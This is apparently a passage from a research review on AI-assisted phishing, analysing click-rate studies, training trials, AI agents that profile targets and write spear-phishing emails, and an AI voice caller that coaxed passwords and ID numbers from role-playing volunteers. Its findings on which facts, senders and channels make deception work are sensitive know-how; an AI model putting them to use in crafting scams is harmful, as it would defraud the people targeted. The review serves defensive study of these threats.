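Findings on gender are inconsistent. In the student experiment, 77% of women and 65% of men fell for the email that appeared to come from a friend. Lain and colleagues found no overall effect of gender after accounting for people's jobs. Women were more susceptible than men among office workers who used computers all day, but men were more susceptible among staff who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop employees at a till. Women held most of these specialised jobs, and people in them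 clicked more than both office workers and employees who rarely used a computer. A study that recorded gender but not occupation could therefore have attributed to gender a difference that was due to occupation.

Groups may also rank differently for different attacks, so a group's response to one email may be a poor guide to its response to another. None of the 17 science students who received the stranger's email gave a password, but 77 of the 96 who received a friend's email did, the highest rate of any field of study. With only 17 students in the first group, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 18%, so this doesn't prove that science students are unusually good at resisting strangers.

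Some people seem to be persistently easier to fool than others, although age and gender are poor ways to identify them. In the hospital trial, 3.5% of employees clicked on at least four of the eight simulated emails, and one person clicked on all eight. If each email had a 12.7% chance of fooling any employee, only about 1.2% would have clicked on four or more. Avoiding past emails is also a limited guide to future behavior, since hundreds of employees avoided the first seven and clicked on the eighth.

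### What training changes

Organisations commonly train staff by sending them simulated phishing messages and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. Early studies of this method, many of them in laboratories, mostly found that it worked. The two large workplace trials had much less encouraging results, and they provide stronger evidence because they compared trained employees with a randomly chosen group who received no lesson.

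In the company study, training appears to have made employees more likely to click. Those assigned to training clicked on about 6.1% of emails, compared with about 5.2% in the control group. This may be because some employees concluded from the training that the company would protect them. In a survey, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. The training was voluntary, and the study did not test whether compulsory training would have done better.

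Training at the hospital lowered the click rate by an average of only 1.7 percentage points across four kinds of lesson. For the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group clicked, compared with 29.9% to 32.0% of each trained group. Employees who had recently completed their required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one but didn't complete it. The lesson may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished a lesson on a plain web page showed no such benefit,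 but the trial did not randomly assign who finished.

The Dutch telephone experiment suggests that the timing of an information campaign also matters. A campaign one week before the call sharply reduced the share of employees who ran the caller's program, but a campaign two weeks before made no detectable difference. The groups were very small, so it is uncertain exactly how quickly the effect fades. Still, a baseline measured just after a campaign could be far too low for the rest of the year.

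Warnings on the email itself reduced clicks much more than training did. In the company study, they cut clicks by about two thirds, and a short warning worked about as well as a detailed one. Part of that effect may come from the study's design, because the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, and employees may have learned that an email with a warning was a test. In daily use, warnings would also appear on legitimate messages, and people might start to ignore them.

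### Borrowing a baseline from another study

Suppose an AI agent sends tailored emails to hospital staff and 20% click. The researchers had no comparison group without AI, so they take a baseline click rate from the literature. The table shows the added effect of AI that they would report.

| Borrowed baseline | Rate | Apparent added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon's median campaign | 1.4% | +18.6 points |
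| Company staff who saw no warnings | 10% | +10 points |
| Mean of 48 papers | 21% | −1 point |
| Hospital staff, vacation email | 30.8% | −10.8 points |

The agent looks very effective in the first row and less effective than an ordinary email in the last. None of the four subtractions isolates the effect of AI, because each also reflects differences in staff, messages, defences and dates. Using figures from the same hospital would not solve the problem, because the agent's result would be 12 points above that of the email about benefits but 11 points below that of the email about vacation policy.

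Researchers could adjust for these differences statistically only if they knew how much each one affects how often people fall for an attack. Sommestad and Karlzén found no established model that predicts how susceptible people will be to a given phishing email. The factors also interact, so a friend's name may help a great deal with one request and very little with another. A study of AI phishing therefore needs its own non-AI arm.

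Published baselines are still useful for planning sample sizes. Ho and colleagues calculated that about 2,100 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points if between 10% and 50% of the control group fell for the attack. The groups in Heiding's study had about 25 people each, far too few to detect a difference that small reliably.

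## Do emails researched and written by AI get more clicks?

Emails that AI researches and writes get more clicks than generic phishing, though the gain is probably smaller than the figures usually quoted. It is less clear whether they do as well as emails from a skilled person, because the two main experiments gave different results. In one, a human's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's, and in the other the rates were the same.

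### An experiment on university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran the larger experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. Of the 7,741 employees, only the 4,010 with public information about them could receive spear phishing. The other 3,731 all received generic emails. The team drew 100 of the 4,010 at random to receive emails from a human writer. It sorted the remaining 3,910 into three groups of similar size, by how much information it had on each person, and drew 200 people at random from each group to receive generic emails. The last 3,310 received AI spear phishing.

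Small open models running on the team's own computers produced the AI spear phishing emails. For each person, they read the first five search results, summarised them in a profile, chose a sender from a list of invented people and wrote the email. Most of these emails were conference invitations, offers to collaborate, seminar announcements or administrative notices. The human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, had the same information and list of senders, and spent seven minutes on each person, five of them on research.

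Everyone in a generic-email group got the same message. The human-written email was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from an earlier training exercise. The AI-written email invited staff to take a survey about communication within the university. The team chose it from three drafts written by a model.

A week before the first emails, the university told staff that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete suspicious messages without clicking. The emails went out during working hours over two weeks. The spam filter let them through by arrangement, but it might not have stopped many otherwise. When the team tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged one email out of 3,949. Clicking led to a page explaining the exercise, and the team counted the clicks without recording who clicked.

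Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0% for AI spear phishing and 24.2% for human spear phishing, compared with 3.7% for the generic email written by AI and 4.1% for the one written by a human. They conclude that AI spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. Their detailed results suggest a smaller gain when recipients of the generic emails are split by whether public information about them was available.

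| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | With public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | With public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI generic | With public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| AI generic | Without | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Human generic | With public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Human generic | Without | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

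The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for AI spear phishing, dividing the 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. Its other three rates divide by emails delivered, so the 10.0% slightly understates the AI's result. This report divides by emails delivered and gets 10.4%. The paper's exact ratio of 2.74 overstates the AI's result. It seems to include clicks on the human's spear phishing emails, because it matches the click rate for all spear phishing (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic phishing (3.9%). For AI spear phishing alone, counting delivered emails throughout, the ratio is 2.6.

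### A like-for-like comparison

A bigger problem is that the spear phishing and generic emails mostly went to different kinds of people. Everyone who received spear phishing had some public information about them, but 85% of those who received a generic email had none. People without public information were much less likely to click on the AI's generic email, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. They were also slightly less likely to click on the human's generic email, though that difference could easily be chance. Some people without public information may rarely use email at work, or may have left the university without anyone closing their accounts.

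The fair comparison is among people with public information, because the team randomly assigned their emails. In this group, the click rate for AI spear phishing was 1.5 times the rate for the AI's generic email and 2.1 times the rate for the human's generic email. The ratios are 2.8 and 2.5 if the comparison uses all recipients of the generic emails, including those without public information.

How many clicks AI spear phishing seems to have added also depends on the comparison group. At the 3.7% rate for all recipients of the AI's generic email, the 3,177 people who received AI spear phishing would have produced about 119 clicks, so the personalised emails appear to have added 211. At the 6.8% rate for people like them, they would have produced about 217, so the emails added about 113.

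Even the fair comparison is imprecise, because only 18 people with public information clicked on the AI's generic email. The 95% interval for AI spear phishing's gain over that email runs from about zero to 6 percentage points. Combining the two generic emails gives a more precise baseline of 32 clicks from 547 people, or 5.9%. The click rate for AI spear phishing was about 4.5 points higher than this baseline, with an interval from 2 to 6.5, or 1.8 times as high.

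The mail system also delivered more of the AI spear phishing emails (96%) than of the AI's generic emails to people with public information (88%). Because the groups were random, the difference probably came from the messages or how the team sent them. Dividing clicks by emails sent keeps the random groups intact and gives click rates of 10.0% for AI spear phishing, 6.0% for the AI's generic email and 4.7% for the human's. The AI spear phishing rate is 1.7 times the rate for the AI's generic email and 2.1 times the rate for the human's.

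These ratios still don't isolate the effect of researching each person, because the emails also differed in topic. The spear phishing emails were mostly invitations and offers, while the generic emails were a password notice and a survey. In the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues, changing the topic alone moved the click rate from under 2% to over 30%. A single well-chosen conference invitation sent to all staff might have produced some of the AI's gain without any research on individuals.

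### The human writer's lead

The comparison between AI and human spear phishing is cleaner, since people were randomly assigned and both kinds of email used the same senders and the same kind of information about recipients. Using AI instead of the human lowered the click rate by about 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 23 points. That gap is too large to be explained by the small number of human-written emails.

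However, the same researcher wrote all 100 emails, so the experiment compares one expert with a particular set of models. Another expert might have done better or worse, and a criminal with no training in persuasion would probably have done worse. The AI's result is also an average over people with very different amounts of public information, and its emails did about half as well with those who had the longest profiles.

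Czybik and colleagues regard their AI result as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because they used small models and a simple search and had warned the staff in advance. This is reasonable for the click rate of the AI emails, but the warning probably reduced clicks on every kind of email, so the gap between AI and generic phishing could have been wider or narrower without it.

They also call the human result an upper bound for more advanced models, but the experiment doesn't support this. A person could spend far more than seven minutes on each target, and a better model could write more persuasive emails than this researcher did.

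### An experiment with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues tested stronger AI on far fewer people. They recruited volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. On the sign-up form, the team told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails but did not mention phishing or click tracking. They mainly used two of the leading models of 2024, GPT-4o to do the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails.

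| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The AI's emails clearly got more clicks than the spam. The difference was 42 percentage points, though its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 17 to 61 points. It is also hard to tell how well this spam represents what people normally receive. It advertised a paid research workshop, which suited an audience of students and researchers, and the team had toned down its wording until ordinary mail services accepted it. The team expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click on the spam.

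The human experts wrote one message for the whole group instead of researching each volunteer. It invited recipients to apply for a place on a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields, and only the name changed from one email to the next. This is closer to generic phishing than to spear phishing. The experiment therefore compared individual research by AI with experts' judgment about what would appeal to a whole group, and found no difference in clicks.

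Of the volunteers who explained their decision, about 40% in the AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. Yet the AI and expert groups clicked at the same rate. A topic that appeals to everyone can apparently make up for a lack of personal detail. Heiding and colleagues point out that this approach would fail with a more varied audience. For example, an invitation that suits most graduate students would not work on the staff of a museum where Ruth Keller pays the bills and her colleagues restore paintings.

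A formatting mistake makes the experts' result harder to interpret. The link in their email should have covered a few words, but in 11 of the 24 emails it also covered the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as intended. The larger link may have attracted attention, in which case the experts' true rate would be nearer 38% than 54% and the AI would have done better. But 5 clicks from 13 people are compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 64%, and Heiding and colleagues suggest that the difference may be noise.

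Human corrections to the AI's work had no detectable effect either. The researchers edited the text of 48% of the emails in that group, usually by changing a word or two, and corrected the information about the target in 8%. Such light editing was unlikely to change the click rate much, and the groups were too small to reveal a slight improvement.

The team had calculated that 100 to 125 participants would be enough to detect a large effect. That was adequate for comparing the AI's emails with spam, but showing that two methods work equally well takes many more people. The study would need about 760 people in each group to reduce the uncertainty about the gap between the AI and the experts from 26 percentage points either way to five.

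### Did AI catch up with human experts?

Humans did much better than AI in an earlier experiment, which Heiding and a partly different team published in 2024. According to Czybik and colleagues, it had 112 participants, and click rates reached 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. The preprint of the later experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, describes its result as a significant improvement over the previous year's studies.

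The AI's best click rate rose from 44% to 54%, while the human experts' rate fell from 79% to 54%. The AI's improvement closed 10 points of the 35-point gap in the first experiment, and the humans' lower rate closed the other 25. Human experts didn't become that much less persuasive in a year, so most of the apparent catching up must come from differences in the emails or participants, or from chance.

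The evidence that the AI's drafts have improved is better. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the newer AI emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in the earlier study. But these were the researchers' own ratings, and an email that experts consider finished will not necessarily get more clicks.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The human had a large lead over the AI in the university experiment but none in the volunteer experiment. This is partly because the volunteer experiment was too small to rule out a 14-point lead like the university's. The results conflict more clearly in relative terms, because the human's click rate at the university was 2.3 times the AI's, while the 95% interval in the volunteer experiment extends only to 1.7 times. Differences in design probably explain much of the rest.

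| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Small open models | Leading commercial models |
| Human emails | Researched and written for each person | One message for everyone |
| Information | Same for the AI and the human | Much more for the AI |
| Recipients | Staff expecting a phishing exercise | Volunteers expecting marketing emails |
| AI click rate | 10.4% | 54% |
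| Human click rate | 24.2% | 54% |

The university study compared a weak AI with a well-informed human. Czybik and colleagues considered poor profiles the main limitation of their emails. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their own models did, but they did not test whether better profiles led to more clicks.

In the volunteer experiment, the AI was strong and the human experts knew only what kind of people would receive their message. The experts' task was also easier than usual because their audience was students and researchers, most of whom could plausibly want to join a research project. The university's staff included administrators and technicians as well as researchers, so a writer had more to gain from looking up each person.

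The recipients' expectations probably explain much of the difference in overall click rates. The university had told its staff to delete suspicious messages, while the volunteers had agreed to receive emails based on their interests and so expected relevant messages from strangers. Neither rate is a good guide to how often people click when they expect nothing unusual.

The two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The university result shows that an informed person could beat small models available in early 2025. The volunteer result shows that leading models of 2024 could write emails that worked about as well as a good message sent to a uniform group, though the margin of error was wide. Neither team tested a leading model against an expert who researched every target, so it is still unknown whether the best models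 match a careful human spear phisher.

### When AI only writes the message

Several larger field studies tested only AI's wording, using emails that a model wrote without researching the individual recipients.

Czybik and colleagues summarise three of these studies. In a university study of 9,129 people, Bethany and colleagues tested lateral phishing, in which the email comes from an account inside the recipient's own organisation. The model's emails could be as effective as those written by people. *The impact of emerging phishing threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) covered 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the model's emails did better than traditional phishing in some cases. Nathan Sniegowski's master's thesis (2025), with 23,743 participants, found that emails from specially trained models often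 seemed more credible.

The generic emails in the Braunschweig experiment fit the same pattern. The AI's survey invitation had a click rate of 3.7% and the human's password notice 4.1%, a difference well within what chance could produce. Human-written password notices in two earlier exercises at the university had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the rates for password notices differed more between exercises than the AI's rate differed from the human's.

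AI wording alone therefore doesn't seem to raise click rates much above what competent human writing achieves. This isn't surprising, since a person writing one message for thousands of recipients can spend a day on it. The high click rates in Weinz and colleagues' study don't contradict this, because a high rate alone doesn't show that AI increased it.

### A security company's results from 2023 to 2025

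Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing simulations and training, has compared AI with its own human specialists. It sends simulated phishing emails to its customers' employees and counts how many fall for them. The company reports that AI was 31% less effective than the specialists in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025.

These are relative figures, and the underlying rates are low. In the last comparison, only about 2 to 3% of recipients fell for the emails, whether the AI or the specialists wrote them, so a 24% advantage means the AI fooled about five more employees per 1,000. That could matter to an attacker who sends a million emails, but readers may take "24% more effective" to mean a much larger change. The difference is also hard to measure, since an experiment would need about 20,000 recipients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting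 a rise from 2.2% to 2.7%.

The series comes from Hoxhunt, which sells protection against these attacks. It is still useful because it covers two years and many ordinary workplaces. The trend is plausible, given how fast the models improved over the period. But better models are only one possible cause. Hoxhunt may also have put more work into the system that used them, and the specialists' emails may have become less effective as employees grew familiar with them.

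Hoxhunt's rates are lower than the 54% in Heiding's volunteer experiment. Hoxhunt tested people whose employers pay for regular simulations, so they know that any email could be a test. Its results are a better guide to workplaces with this training than to the general public. The 54% probably doesn't describe either group.

### Tests of newer models

All the field experiments described here used models from early 2025 or earlier, which are considerably weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Two more recent studies of AI spear phishing asked people for their opinions of emails and did not record real clicks.

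*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that AI had written using public social media data with real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. A different group of participants rated each set, and they rated the AI emails as more realistic and less suspicious. Among the 35 AI emails analysed, those that participants considered more personal also tended to arouse less suspicion. As in Heiding's comparison with spam, the two sets differed in both authorship and personalisation, so the ratings do not show what AI contributed beyond the personal details.

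The survey by Francia and colleagues also recorded what people said they would do. Ratings and stated intentions can show which of two emails looks more convincing, but they can't be converted into a click rate or an estimate of how much AI raises an attack's success.

Newer models could well narrow the gap that Czybik and colleagues found, since much of it seems to come from profiles that a stronger model would write better. It is harder to predict whether newer models would improve on the 54% click rate in Heiding's experiment. An expert's message, shared across recipients, reached the same rate there, and some people ignore even legitimate emails that would interest them.

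### How 54% became a statistic about real attacks

The most widely quoted figure in this field is that 54% of people click on AI phishing, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The 54% comes from a small experiment in which 14 of 26 volunteers clicked, but it has since been repeated as a claim about crime.

The preprint appeared at the end of 2024. Its summary gives all four click rates and states that the AI's emails performed "on par with human experts and 350% better than the control group". Both comparisons are accurate, but only the one with the control group was widely repeated.

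In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported in its *Digital Defense Report*, a widely read annual review of threats, that AI-automated emails "achieved 54% click-through rates compared to 12% for standard attempts" (quoted in PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*). These rates are identical to the preprint's and almost certainly come from it. The report lists the preprint in its references, but the note there mentions only the estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

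Microsoft's infographic *AI's double-edged influence* (2026), which is based on the report, repeats the two percentages without naming any study. It places them between statistics on automated account sign-ups and ransomware, both of which describe real attacks. An endnote attributes all data without a stated source to Microsoft's incident-response team, for July 2024 to June 2025. A reader who followed that note would conclude that Microsoft had measured the 54% while investigating real breaches.

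News coverage then dropped the remaining context. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reported that AI-generated phishing emails are 4.5 times more likely to fool recipients, and attributed the finding to Microsoft's report. It took the figures from the technology site The Register. PC Gamer also took the story from The Register, and its headline states that people fall for AI phishing 4.5 times more often than for "human ones".

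That headline reverses one of the experiment's main results. The emails that human experts wrote for the experiment had a 54% click rate, the same as the AI's. "Standard attempts" is too favorable a label for the emails with a 12% click rate, which were all copies of one spam message that the researchers had rewritten to get it through filters. Everyone in the experiment had volunteered to receive emails, and nobody received a malicious link.

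The figure is a poor estimate of how many employees will click on the next AI-written email. In Braunschweig, where more than 100 times as many people received AI spear phishing, about 10% clicked. But that rate comes from one university whose staff were expecting a test.

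## Which step of the agent's work makes the difference?

An agent attacking Ruth Keller would find out about the roof repairs, decide to pose as the roofing firm and write the email. If she clicked, any of these steps could be the reason. The evidence suggests that the agent's research helps mainly by supplying a few accurate facts that suit the recipient's work and let the agent pose as a familiar sender. Further facts seem to add little, though no experiment has yet measured the effects of research, choice of sender and wording separately.

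### Varying one step at a time

To measure what one step contributes, researchers have to change that step and keep the others the same. They could send everyone at the museum an email from the same invented supplier, in the same style, and mention a real project in half of the emails, chosen at random. The difference in clicks between the two halves would measure the effect of the agent's research. They could test the effect of identity by changing only the sender, and the effect of wording by changing only who writes the email.

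Jagatic and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of identity, since sending the same message under a friend's name raised their success rate by 56 percentage points. But the attackers needed research to learn the friend's name, so the gain came partly from research and partly from impersonation. For wording, the closest comparison is between two generic emails in the Braunschweig experiment, one written by AI and one by a human, which did about equally well but covered different topics. Heiding's experiment doesn't separate the steps, because the AI's emails differed from the experts' in both author and amount of research.

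In Braunschweig, the human writer and the models had the same information, so the human's 14-point lead over AI spear phishing must have come from selecting the facts, matching a sender to the person or writing the email.

### Adding workplace details

Francia and colleagues varied how much information the model had about the recipient, using four levels of detail that each added facts to the one below. Each of their 180 participants rated eight simulated emails in random order, two from each level, which produced 1,436 usable ratings.

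| Facts given to the model | How convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each extra level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing (95% interval 1.3 to 3.5) and raised the odds of a stated click by 28%. The increase was uneven, since adding job responsibilities did not raise stated clicks, and only the top level differed clearly from the bottom one, by about 11 percentage points. The top level added a coworker and a project together, so the study can't show which of them mattered, or what either would do without the job title and responsibilities.

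Extra detail also made people less likely to report phishing. Reports fell from about 25% of all responses at the lowest level to 16% at the highest. An intruder who needs to go unnoticed could benefit from fewer reports even if no more people clicked.

### Details that backfired

Participants also explained what made their highest- and lowest-rated emails more or less convincing. A third of their comments about personal details were negative (109 of 329). Some emails mentioned tasks the person never does or a team the workplace doesn't have, and others referred to an event too vaguely to be believable. The participants had supplied the facts about themselves, so many of these errors probably came from details the model invented to go with those facts. A real agent would also make mistakes when researching the person.

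A message with accurate facts could also come through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments about the use of email, 58 were negative, often because the person would have expected a call or a message on the office chat system. If the roofing firm always telephones, Ruth might distrust an email from it even if every detail about the roof is right. The comments don't show how many clicks such a mismatch prevents, because the researchers did not insert errors at random.

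### Who the email seems to come from

Francia and colleagues let the model choose the sender and afterwards sorted the emails by type of sender. Participants said they would open the link in 31% of emails from a department or organisation, 35% of those from a named person, and 47% of those from a named person who mentioned the participant's real coworker. The analysis was exploratory, and all 300 emails in the last group were at the top level of detail, so their higher rate may reflect the added information rather than the type of sender.

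The published totals allow a comparison within the top level, where the model always had the same kinds of facts. Participants would have opened the link in 142 of the 300 emails (47%) from a named person who mentioned the coworker, but in only 12 of the other 58 (21%). That gap is more than twice the one between the top and bottom levels. It suggests that a coworker's name helps only if a suitable sender uses it. However, the model may have picked different senders for different jobs or stories, and those could explain the gap instead.

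An earlier experiment randomly assigned how much attackers knew about their targets. *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (Xu, 2023) describes SpearSim, a simulation with 28 groups of four students. In each group, one student wrote phishing emails to the other three, who were managing the inboxes of fictional employees. Each attacker wrote nine emails by adapting templates, without using AI. Half of the attackers knew only basic facts about their targets, such as name, location and education, while the rest also knew about the target's family, bank, job and colleagues.

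Targets suspected 44% of the emails from attackers with basic facts and 19% of those from attackers with more information. If targets responded to every email they did not suspect, the extra information raised the success rate from 56% to 81%, a factor of about 1.4. The odds of a response rose much more, roughly tripling, because success was common in both groups.

Putting more kinds of facts into an email made no detectable difference, though some of the groups compared had as few as six emails. The identity the attacker chose seemed to matter much more. Emails impersonating friends and coworkers succeeded far more often than those impersonating commercial organisations. When Xu controlled for identity instead of the type of story, the estimated effect of extra information fell from tripling the odds of success to doubling them, and the remaining effect could be due to chance. This is consistent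 with information helping partly by showing attackers whom to impersonate.

However, the attackers chose these identities themselves, and a friend or colleague suited the job-application story better than the bank-account story. Attackers with more information also worked harder, making an average of 167 more edits per email, and heavily edited emails did better. An AI agent might not benefit from more information in the same way.

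SpearSim also provides some evidence that wording matters. Attackers whose first language was English succeeded about 1.8 more times in nine attempts than the others. Language models can write fluent English for anyone, so they may be most useful to attackers who can't write it themselves.

### Why the longest profiles did worst

More information about a target does not always help. In Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues found that the people with the longest profiles clicked least. The table compares the study's AI spear phishing with the two generic emails, combined, that went to randomly chosen people with profiles of the same length.

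| Length of profile | Clicks on AI spear phishing | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models diluted the facts. When given more material, the models paraphrased more, and the emails strayed further from the profile's main topics. Alternatively, people with long profiles, who are often prominent, may be warier of email.

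If people with long profiles were warier in general, they should also have clicked less on the generic emails, but they clicked on those about as often as everyone else (5.5% compared with 6.0%). This slightly favours dilution. The long-profile group made only ten clicks on generic emails, so its true rate could still be half that of the others, as it was for spear phishing.

The test would also miss wariness that is limited to one kind of email. Senior academics probably get many unsolicited conference invitations, which were among the AI's usual topics. They may have learned to ignore those without getting better at spotting a fake password notice.

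The evidence for dilution also has gaps. The profiles' resemblance to their source text fell most between short and medium profiles, where the click rate hardly changed. The typical email contained 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for shorter ones, so emails based on long profiles may have reused more words in total. Profile length also doesn't measure accuracy, and the team noticed that some profiles blended people with similar names.

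Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly shortening some of the long profiles before the model writes the emails. If dilution is the cause, the shortened profiles should produce more clicks from the same kind of people.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* helps explain why a longer profile might add so little. In a sample of 200 public Instagram accounts, most of the information came from the first few posts, and by the tenth each new post added almost nothing. The emails used only one or two real facts about the person, and models invented most of the other names and places.

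Raters' average suspicion was 2.75 out of 5 for the AI emails and 4.44 for real phishing emails. Among the AI emails, a believable sender was correlated with lower suspicion almost as strongly as personalisation was. But the raters were not the targets and could not tell which details were invented. The targets could, so they might have been much more suspicious.

### How accurate are automated profiles?

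*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that 88% of profiles were judged correct and sufficient, while another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information. The tool that produced the profiles already knew each volunteer's affiliation and field.

Accuracy can be far lower when the agent starts with only an email address. Maroni (2026) tested each step of such a system in *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano.

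| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Right name among the guesses, standard company address | 91% |
| Right name among the guesses, personal address | 56% |
| Right full name selected after searching | 51% |
| Topic suited the profile the system had found | 86% |
| Topic suited the real person | 51% |
| Email was coherent and well written | 94% |

The writing was nearly always good, even when the research was wrong. The system often chose a sensible topic for the wrong person, and the gap between 86% and 51% shows how that early mistake carried through to later steps.

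Maroni then sent personalised emails to 28 students, eight of whom clicked. The system got five students' names wrong, and none of them clicked, compared with 8 of the 23 it addressed correctly. If the name made no difference, all eight clicks would still fall among those 23 students about 16% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the name matters. The topic made a clearer difference. Seven of the 14 students whose email suited their interests clicked, compared with 1 of the other 14. But students whose interests are easy to find online may also differ from the others in ways that affect whether they click.

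A generic email to another 28 students drew one click. But students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Maroni recruited the first group from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning, while the IT department supplied the second from the university's engineering students. The difference between 8 clicks and 1 may therefore partly reflect who received each email.

### How far more information helps

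Adding facts to an email makes it more likely to contain a mistake. In the study by Chen and colleagues, about 93% of the facts an agent collected were correct. If errors are independent, an email with one such fact contains a mistake 7% of the time, and an email with five contains at least one 30% of the time. If a single mistake ruined an email, five correct facts would have to be about a third more persuasive than one for the two emails to succeed equally often. In practice, people may overlook some errors, but the risk of error is why adding facts can stop helping.

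A few well-chosen facts probably do make an attack more likely to succeed. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, the full set of workplace details raised the rate at which respondents said they would click by about 11 percentage points, but those details were more accurate than the ones an agent would gather. None of these studies shows that a long profile works better than a short, accurate one.

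A full factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the steps, could properly measure how much each step contributes. With two versions each of research, identity and wording, it would have eight arms. If 10% of people click with one version of a step and 13% with the other, the experiment would need about 4,700 people for a 90% chance of detecting that difference, and it could use the same people to test all three steps. It would need about 19,000 people to detect an equally large interaction, such as a coworker's name adding three percentage points more with one type of sender than with another.

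Some combinations are hard to create, because an attacker who has done no research can't pose as a recipient's colleague. Researchers could avoid this problem by researching everyone and using the results to choose each sender, then including personal facts in only half of the emails. They could also pick some people at random to receive an email based on a colleague's profile, with only the recipient's name changed. The writing and number of facts would stay the same, so any drop in clicks would show how much it matters that the facts are about the right person.

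## Do AI conversations and cloned voices succeed more often than human callers?

The email experiments stop at the first click, but Ruth Keller might reply to the roofing firm's message to ask why the bank account has changed, or ring the number in it. In typed conversations, AI has done better than trained people in two sets of experiments, although one was very small and the other did not involve fraud. On the telephone, AI callers have persuaded people to reveal confidential information, but no published trial seems to have compared them with human callers on live calls, so nobody knows how much AI adds to a call's chance of success.

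### What a conversation changes

In a conversation, an attacker can hear the target's doubts and answer them, whereas the writer of an email has to guess them in advance. The attacker can also build trust before asking for anything, or switch to a smaller request after a refusal. Mandiant, a security company quoted by the North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026), describes such attacks as "a live person steering the conversation in real-time" and considers them harder for automated defences to stop. Ruth would also have less time to think during a call than with an email, which she can leave for later.

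The chat format alone may add little to an attacker's success. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied people choosing products with the help of a chatbot. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of people chose one, which was not detectably more than without the chatbot. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and the researchers had told people to expect promotion. Picking a sponsored product is a much smaller mistake than paying a fraudster, but the result suggests that attackers gain from a conversation mainly by using it to persuade.

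### An AI caller and 240 pretend secretaries

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested ViKing, a system that makes phone calls and holds conversations without a human operator. It converts the other person's speech to text, composes a reply with a language model and speaks the reply aloud. ViKing had only the person's name and did no research on them, unlike an agent that researches its target before impersonating someone.

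The researchers recruited 240 online volunteers to play the secretary of an invented company, because asking people for their real passwords would have been unethical. They gave the volunteers both public and confidential facts about the company. Each volunteer took three calls in random order. Two were harmless, and in the third ViKing posed as someone with a reason to want the chief executive's direct phone number, or the secretary's password or Social Security number. The volunteers did not know that the callers were AI, or that one of them was an attacker.

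In total, 124 of the 240 people (52%) revealed the confidential information. The rate fell as the researchers gave stronger warnings. Readers can work out the results for each kind of information from the published reasons for failed attacks.

| Instructions to the secretary | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
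| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be careful, because phone attackers have targeted the company before | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

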